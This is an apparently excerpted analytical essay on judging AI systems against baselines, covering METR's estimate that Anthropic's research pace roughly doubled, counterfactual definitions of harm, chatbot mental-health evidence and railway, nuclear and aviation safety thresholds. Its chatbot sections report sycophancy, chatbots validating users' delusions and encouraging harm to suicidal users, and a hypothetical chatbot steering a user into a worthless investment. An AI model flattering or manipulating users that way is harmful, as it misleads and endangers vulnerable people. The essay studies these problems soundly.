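Almost everyone at Anthropic uses its models, so nobody there can serve as a comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore compares the company with its own past. From August to October 2026, a small METR team reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

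The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen since March 2024. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
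| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate varies more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, under different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Members of the METR team also disagreed on the overall judgement.

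A one-time jump is also hard to distinguish from a steeper trend. Suppose an index had been rising by one point a month, and six months after a break it is up 12 points instead of 6. The index may have jumped by 6 points once, or its slope may have doubled. After another six months, the total rise would be 18 points if it had jumped and 24 if its slope had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos. METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models, which make a lasting change in slope more plausible.

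The earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the index rose by 10 points a year before and 19 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9, but if the normal pace was 13, the ratio is about 1.5. METR gives a slow earlier period as one possible explanation for why the figure for all developers is lower. The other is that rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Both explanations concern well-specified tasks, so neither shows how much faster the models are improving at open-ended work.

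### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A faster pace doesn't show what caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the earlier one rather than 1.9 times, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

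Some of METR's evidence is public. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI people try far more ideas. But another named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

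Growth in staff or computing power would explain a steeper trend only if that growth had sped up, because the old trend already includes the old rate of growth. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, was not the cause.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI-assisted researchers have more ideas worth testing, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this research compute in proportion. The argument uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

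software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share of the acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 44% (55% of 80%).

Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so the 44% depends on how much the company actually added. The 44% also compares Anthropic with a company that lost AI but kept the larger computing budget. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth having, a company without AI would not have bought it, so an estimate of the total effect of having AI should include the effect of that computing power. A regulator deciding whether to restrict research compute needs to estimate the two effects separately.

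Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, but the company also has an interest in how the public sees its pace. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redactions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

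Readers can therefore dispute the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the matter, but it would let other people assess those interpretations for themselves.

It matters whether the factor is just under or just over two because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as before, where AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. METR's uncertainty is so wide that the data can't show whether the true figure was above or below two.

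### From eight times the code to a faster researcher

Another approach starts with something easier to count, such as merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, so the old trend is unusually easy to extend. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity rather than quality.

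In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure implies for researchers' total output. Kwa began with a standard economic model in which research requires both code and everything else researchers do, such as thinking, planning and writing:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get 2.83 times as much done.

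That value of β is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, the formula would give exactly 2.

The basic formula also assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time coding. Kwa therefore tried a more general model with an elasticity, σ, which measures how easily code can stand in for other work:

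| σ | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much, and they gain time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough. This stability is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is about 7.4, which is close to eight.

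The quality of the code is a more serious problem. With β at 0.5, the basic formula gives a speed-up of at least 2 only if researchers produce at least four times as much useful code. No more than half of the eightfold increase can therefore be padding. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4, just above the required 4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, as Kwa thinks likely, the estimated speed-up falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

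Kwa still thinks the speed-up is probably above 2, with a central estimate of 2.5. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, so more verbose code is unlikely to explain most of the later rise to 8 times. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the result would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

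Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that much of it may have very little value, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much real code. The basic formula then gives a speed-up of only 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write code because it's fun with AI. Line counts alone can't resolve this, but it would help to have engineers judge a sample of old and new code without knowing which is which.

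Speeding up researchers speeds up the company's overall progress by less, because experiments still need computing power. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 times becomes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77 times, for research as a whole. Doubling the pace of research would take a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 times.

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate and gets a larger number. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms account for 60% of progress and training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour must speed up by 2.7 squared, or about 7 times. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 once researchers have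 used up the easiest ideas.

That is close to the 12 that staff gave in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because small changes in the assumptions change the answer a lot. If AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or if Anthropic greatly expanded its research compute, the labour speed-up needed is much smaller.

### Asking people what they would have done

Surveys measure what people believe would have happened without the system. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

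Part of the gap may come from tasks that people would not have done without AI. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 60 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 90 hours without AI, so AI appears to have made the researcher 2.25 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 15 hours of the other work, the researcher has produced 45 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of 12.5%.

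The city could make the same mistake by asking staff how long their work would have taken without the system. They could truthfully say that reading all the messages would take ten people a year. But the city would never have paid for that, so the answer doesn't show what would have happened without the system.

METR worded the value question in several ways. One version asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer "half" to the second version. But the answers to the two versions were noticeably inconsistent, which suggests that many people don't have a clear estimate in mind.

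Even consistent answers can be wrong. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so both results can be true, but the trial is a reason to doubt the recollection. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

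METR also looked closely at seven respondents who answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be keener on AI than those who didn't.

METR had similar objections to the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's surveys for two of its models around that time each had fewer than 20 participants, so a single answer accounted for more than 5 percentage points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

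METR recommends improving surveys by asking about value rather than speed, and by prioritizing managers and people who study productivity over the workers themselves. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls on Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it.

Researchers can also ask people what they would give up to keep AI. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied widely and most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. It suggests making the question real by taking away some respondents' AI for a month, with some probability. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and if a lottery decided who lost access, researchers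 could compare the work of those who lost it with the work of those who kept it.

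## Measuring harm when the alternative is disputed

A system can help people on average and still leave some of them worse off. To measure that harm, an evaluator has to decide what each person would otherwise have had, and people can disagree about this even when they accept the same data.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

On the comparative account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this idea into a formula that an AI system could use to choose between actions.

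The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would have lived without treatment.

For a person who had outcome y, the formula is

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

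U is how good an outcome is for that person. The default is the action the evaluator measures harm against, which here is no treatment. Each y\* is an outcome the person might have had under the default, and P(y\*) is its probability given what actually happened. The "max" means that only outcomes better than the real one count.

Let recovery be worth 1 and death 0. Someone who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of recovering without it, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 per patient. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

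Benefit is measured the same way in reverse, and the average effect is benefit minus harm. The average effect is the same for both treatments, at 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, so it can't be used to choose between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the average outcome. With λ at 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Treatment 2 would have to cure about 87% of patients, and kill only 13%, to match treatment 1's score.

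### Why a perfect trial leaves bounds

A randomised trial of either treatment would find that 50% of patients recover without it and 80% with it. No patient goes through both, so the trial can't show how many of those who died would have lived. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the range that fits such data. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, then

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

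Everyone harmed must be among both the 50% who would recover without treatment and the 20% who die with it. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 20%. The two treatments actually harm 0% and 10% of patients. Both figures fall within this range, and a larger trial would not narrow it.

Information about the patients can narrow the range of possible harm rates. Suppose half of the patients are young, and their recovery rate is 90% without treatment and 100% with it. The old recover at a rate of 10% without treatment and 60% with it. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment can't have killed any young patients, and it harmed at most 10% of the old. The upper limit on harm across all patients therefore falls from 20% to 5%. According to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025), dividing people into two well-chosen groups is enough to get the tightest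 possible upper or lower limit, although the best division may be different for each.

Kallus's warning applies to software as well as medicine. If half of a website's users click on a link under the old design and half click on it under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half of the users and put off the other half.

### Is the average a better guide?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that counting the people harmed can lead to absurd choices. They invented three options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill:

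| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get tuberculosis that resists even strong drugs, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death, resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects and recovery without them. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the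 doctor ends up with a worse option than the original one.

The doctor's rule ignores the size of each gain or loss, and it changes the default at every step. Measuring all three options against no treatment would also remove the circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a numerical value and compare averages, which a trial can estimate directly instead of only bounding. But they show that suitable values can put the three options in any order, so the dispute becomes one about how much worse death is than drug resistance.

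The average effect also doesn't distinguish between the two treatments in the first example. A patient may well consider them equal, since the chance of survival is 80% either way. A doctor may not, because many people think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. How much weight this distinction deserves is an ethical question, so evaluators should report the average effect and the bounds on harm separately and let others decide.

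### Choosing the default

Whether an act is harmful can depend on the default. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him, so the sensible default is that she keeps them. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them would harm him. Richens and colleagues give no general rule for finding the default, which they regard as part of the evaluator's question.

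Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, which is a level of wellbeing rather than an action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

Their example of a waiter who gets no tip shows how the default can depend on custom. In the United States, where waiters rely on tips, the default includes one, so a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe the default doesn't include a tip, so the same customer does no harm.

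The two approaches can disagree about accidents. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm. Beckers and colleagues find that implausible, and they avoid it by using a reasonable level of health as the default. Richens and colleagues would instead compare the drug with no treatment. They also object that Beckers and colleagues allow too many alternatives, so treatment 1 can count as harmful because some of the patients who died would have survived treatment 2.

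Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have done for this patient. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Both sides can agree on every fact about the scan and still disagree about whether the patient was harmed.

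### Harm without a comparison

Another approach is to define harm without a default. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman gives a non-comparative account, in which harming people means causing them something bad in itself, such as pain, disease or death. On this account, someone who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river has harmed her, even though the rescue justified it.

A non-comparative account of harm works well when something else would have caused the same damage. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user to put all their savings into a worthless company, an hour before a friend would have done the same. The user would have lost the money anyway, so there is no harm on a simple comparison. Under the non-comparative account, we can still blame the chatbot. Companies also can't excuse themselves by saying that their customers had only bad alternatives.

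Richens and colleagues have two objections to a non-comparative account of harm. The first is that "cause" already involves a comparison, because working out what caused a loss usually means asking what would have happened otherwise. The second is that people can be harmed without ending up badly off. A thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, who is still rich. A non-comparative account is therefore most useful for injuries that are plainly bad and have an obvious cause. It is less useful when a system fails to prevent something, as in the city that receives a million messages a year.

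### The city's 1,960 missed messages

The city's AI system flagged 12,000 messages that needed action within days, and it missed an estimated 1,960 more, judging by an audit sample. Assume that people get help if somebody flags or reads their message, and not otherwise. The number of people the system harmed then depends on the default:

| Default | Harmed by the system | Helped by the system | Net effect |
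|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads any messages | 0 | 12,000 | +12,000 |
| Staff read a random 1% | 20 | 11,880 | +11,860 |
| Hired readers find 85% of urgent messages | 1,666 | 1,800 | +134 |
| A careful reader finds every one | 1,960 | 0 | −1,960 |

Under the old practice, each of the 1,960 writers would have had a 1% chance of staff reading their message. The formula therefore assigns each of them a harm of 0.01. This adds up to about 20 people who lost help they would have had, though nobody can identify them.

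The third row assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent of the system's. If the readers would have found every message the system missed, the system harmed all 1,960 people. If they would have missed the same messages, it harmed nobody. The net effect is +134 in either case.

One good reason to use the old practice as the default is that it's what the writers would really have got. It is the right comparison for a council deciding whether to go back to it, which would leave 11,860 more people without help. But it sets a very low standard. A system that missed 10,000 of the 13,960 urgent messages would have harmed only 100 people by this measure. The old practice also becomes less relevant as writers come to trust the system and no longer phone as well as write, because a missed message may then leave them without help they would have found elsewhere.

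The case for using the careful reader as the default rests on what the city owes people who say they are in danger. The city could have hired ten people to read every message, and the family of someone who wrote in may not care that it never did. However, no real reader finds every urgent message, so this default is closer to a target than to a real alternative. It is also unfair to apply it only to the new system, because by the same standard the old practice would count as having harmed about 13,820 people.

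The ten hired readers are the best default if the council could pay for them. Whichever default it chooses, it should choose before it sees the results. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, requires the contract to fix a safe default for each action in advance, so that an agent's operator can't later choose the one that makes the agent look least harmful.

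### What does a chatbot replace?

The alternative is even less clear for people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Ben Tappin argued that the effect of chatbots on society depends on what people would have done instead, and that studies often compare chatbot use with some other alternative.

One of Tappin's examples is a study in *Science* about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who used a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study also found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly strangers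 on the internet and advice columnists. A user's friends might be at least as flattering as the chatbot.

An experiment on loneliness shows how much a chatbot's measured benefit can depend on what it is compared with. People spent 15 minutes either talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities didn't reduce it. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends. Tappin makes the same point about the Therabot trial, which compared the chatbot with a waiting list.

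The question also matters in law because the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems that lead people to a harmful decision "that they would not have otherwise taken". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that defines "otherwise".

Tappin's argument is sound as an account of effects, but it is hard to apply. As Tappin concedes, people are unreliable about what they would have done otherwise, and chatbots can change the alternatives. For example, a friend someone would once have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

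A more serious objection is that a developer shouldn't always be judged against the activity its chatbot replaces. If the company could have released a less flattering version at little cost, users of the flattering one have a complaint even if they would otherwise have sat alone. Comparing two chatbots, as the *Science* study does, is a reasonable way to examine that choice, though a neutral chatbot would be a better alternative than a hostile one. Tappin accepts that different goals call for different comparisons, so the disagreement is mostly about which goal matters.

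The evidence on what chatbots replace is mixed. Morris, Hill and colleagues (2025) report in the *Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey* that 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition were receiving treatment in 2023/4, and only 17.9% were receiving psychological therapy. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) reports that in 2025 more than half a million people referred for talking therapy on the National Health Service never reached the top of the waiting list. For many people, the alternative to a chatbot may be no professional help.

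But Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and found that about 71% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 31% said they couldn't afford professional support. Some respondents might otherwise have talked to a friend, and others might have told nobody. Their reasons for using AI don't settle what they would have done without it.

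It also suggests that an average could hide harm. Three quarters of the participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to the others but more harmful experiences and more reliance on AI. Two thirds of those who had actively thought about killing themselves said that a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of the rest. Chatbots may respond worse to people in greater distress, or those people may raise subjects that chatbots are more likely to handle badly.

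### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* cites 800 million weekly users, which would make these groups about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

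These are estimates of prevalence, the share of people in some condition, not of ChatGPT's effect. Even if all 1.2 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, it may have helped or hurt any of them. Prevalence can even move in the opposite direction from harm. If a chatbot becomes a better listener, more people may tell it they are suicidal, and the figure will rise although nobody is worse off.

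The figures are also sensitive to detection errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users show signs of suicidal planning. A detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 of the other 999,000 will count 1,500 users, or 0.15%. It wrongly flags only 0.06% of the users who show no such signs, but they make up two fifths of everyone it flags.

OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of the company's guidelines on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. This figure compares the responses of two versions of a model, and better responses may not lead to better outcomes for users. For example, OpenAI trains its models to direct people to crisis helplines. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, nearly everyone whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support approved of the suggestion, but there was no detectable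 link between receiving it and contacting a professional. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest link.

### Three candidate baselines

Turning prevalence into an effect requires a baseline, and the easiest one to find is the general population. Rethink Mental Illness' *Rates of people living with a common mental health condition* (2025) reports that 6.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in England had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers a week. Over a year, OpenAI's figure could amount to anything from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each time. The survey also asked about thoughts, while OpenAI looked for explicit signs of planning or intent, and many people who have such thoughts never type them into a chatbot. The comparison therefore can't show whether ChatGPT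 users are at more or less risk than other people, or whether ChatGPT is the reason for any difference.

Comparing users with their earlier selves removes fixed differences between people, such as age or a family history of illness. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health harm linked with chatbots. In 45% of them, the user appeared to have developed a mental illness for the first time, and in another 11% an existing illness seemed to have got worse. But people sent in reports because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often it does. Some illnesses would also have begun anyway. If 2 in 10,000 people developed psychosis each year regardless of chatbot use, 800 million users would include 160,000 new cases a year. Before-and-after comparisons can also make chatbots look helpful, because people who start using one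 at their worst moment will tend to feel better later.

People who seek other help, such as those who call a helpline or join a waiting list for therapy, are probably closer to chatbot users in their level of distress. They also did something that chatbot users might have done instead. But a person who fears being a burden may avoid helplines, and the most severely ill may go straight to hospital. The groups also overlap, since most people in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues were already receiving care.

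To see how far apart the answers can be, suppose that 30% of people who turned to a chatbot in distress are in crisis a month later:

| Baseline | Share in crisis | Apparent effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 2% | +28 points |
| Same users when they started | 45% | −15 points |
| People who sought other help | 32% | −2 points |

The general population is the worst comparison here because most people in it weren't in distress to begin with. The third baseline is the most informative if the evaluator can match people on how ill they were at the start. Randomly offering some people access to the chatbot would be even better.

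Even such a trial could leave the number harmed very uncertain. Suppose that 68% of people avoid a crisis without the chatbot and 70% with it. By Kallus's formula, the chatbot could have harmed nobody or as many as 30%. Individual cases then become more useful. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counts 11 suicides that people have linked to chatbots since March 2023, but stresses that a link doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause. Such a count also leaves out any suicides that chatbots prevented. But the conversations can show whether a chatbot encouraged suicide or urged the person to get help. In 49% of the 102 reports of clear delusions in *Delusions and Harms*, for instance, the chatbot had validated the false belief. A coroner or a court can combine a transcript with what is known about the person's earlier health and judge whether the chatbot probably contributed.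 Similarly, a pathologist could tell treatment 2 from treatment 1 by finding poison in the patients who died after treatment 2.

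## Deciding how safe is safe enough without a comparison

Even when an evaluator knows how often a system fails, somebody has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. A relative standard requires a system to be no worse than something else, such as when regulators compare robotaxis with human drivers. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit. The city's message-reading system is far better than the old arrangement, but it misses about 200 urgent pleas a year and the council's limit is 50.

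### Rules from the railways

European railway engineers have a relative rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition under which a new system "must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art". "Globally" means that the rule compares total risk. If an old train design causes six deaths in collisions and two at the doors, a new one that causes three in collisions and four at the doors passes, because total deaths fall from eight to seven.

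GAMAB requires an existing system for comparison, so nobody could have used it to judge whether the first railway was safe enough. It also doesn't specify which existing system to use, which is the same problem as choosing the default when measuring harm.

A second railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality or MEM, can be applied without an earlier system for comparison. It starts from the natural death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, roughly 5 to 15. The European railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. The usual reasoning is that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so one new system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or one death a year per 100,000 people exposed.

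The number of deaths MEM allows depends on who counts as exposed. If all 700,000 residents of the city count, MEM allows its message-reading system to cause seven deaths a year. If only the 2,000 people who send urgent pleas count, it allows one death in 50 years. The second reading better fits the rule's purpose of protecting each individual, because the first would allow seven deaths a year among those 2,000 people, an annual risk of 1 in 286 for each of them. The figure of 20 systems is also only a convention.

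### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", divides risks into three bands. A risk in the top band is intolerable whatever the benefits, and one in the bottom band needs no further action. In the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions are no longer reasonable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits for British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

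In the middle band, the operator compares the system with safer versions of itself, so ALARP works even if nothing like the system existed before. Suppose the city could catch 60 of the 200 missed pleas by making its system more sensitive, which would send staff another 3,000 messages a year. Reading those messages would take about 50 hours, so the city should plainly do it. Finding the other 140 might require ten people to read everything else. The city could argue that this is out of proportion, though 140 people in danger is a lot to weigh against ten salaries. ALARP requires the city to debate this openly, but it doesn't set the limits of the bands.

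### One in a billion

The best-known absolute limit comes from aviation. American regulators say failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe per 114,155 years of continuous flight.

Even this absolute limit began as a comparison with existing aircraft. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one failure per billion hours.

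AI developers have no comparable accident record, and they mostly set their own limits. These are usually capability thresholds, such as being able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, that trigger stronger safeguards. Such thresholds don't set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they define tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify, and all got less than 25%.

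### Marginal risk

Many developers use marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, instead of a fixed limit. One strong reason to do so is that the total risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, while an uplift trial can at least measure how much a model helps people with one dangerous task. Marginal risk also helps developers focus on safeguards that make a difference, since blocking instructions in a chatbot achieves little if anyone can find them with a search engine.

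*MARIA* (2025) argues that absolute limits are rarely workable, so evaluators should compare a new system with the process it replaces. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but says that developers should state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% increase in deaths means 50,000 more deaths a year if the danger already kills a million people annually, but less than one if it kills ten.

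A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack would be 1% without generative AI, is 1.8% with the models already available, and will be 2% once a new model comes out. The new model's marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points compared with today, but 1 percentage point compared with a world without generative AI.

Developers don't agree on a baseline. The table draws on *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, and, for Google DeepMind, on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

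| Developer | Baseline in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world in 2023, when first assessing a model without safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The world "without generative AI", for cyberattacks |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Microsoft | Tools available now, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | Everything available now, including other leading models |

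Several of these policies also let a developer take its rivals' behaviour into account. Under OpenAI's policy of April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI was revising the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

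Even a clearly stated baseline is useful only if evaluations measure against it. Most still don't do so systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

### How baselines drift

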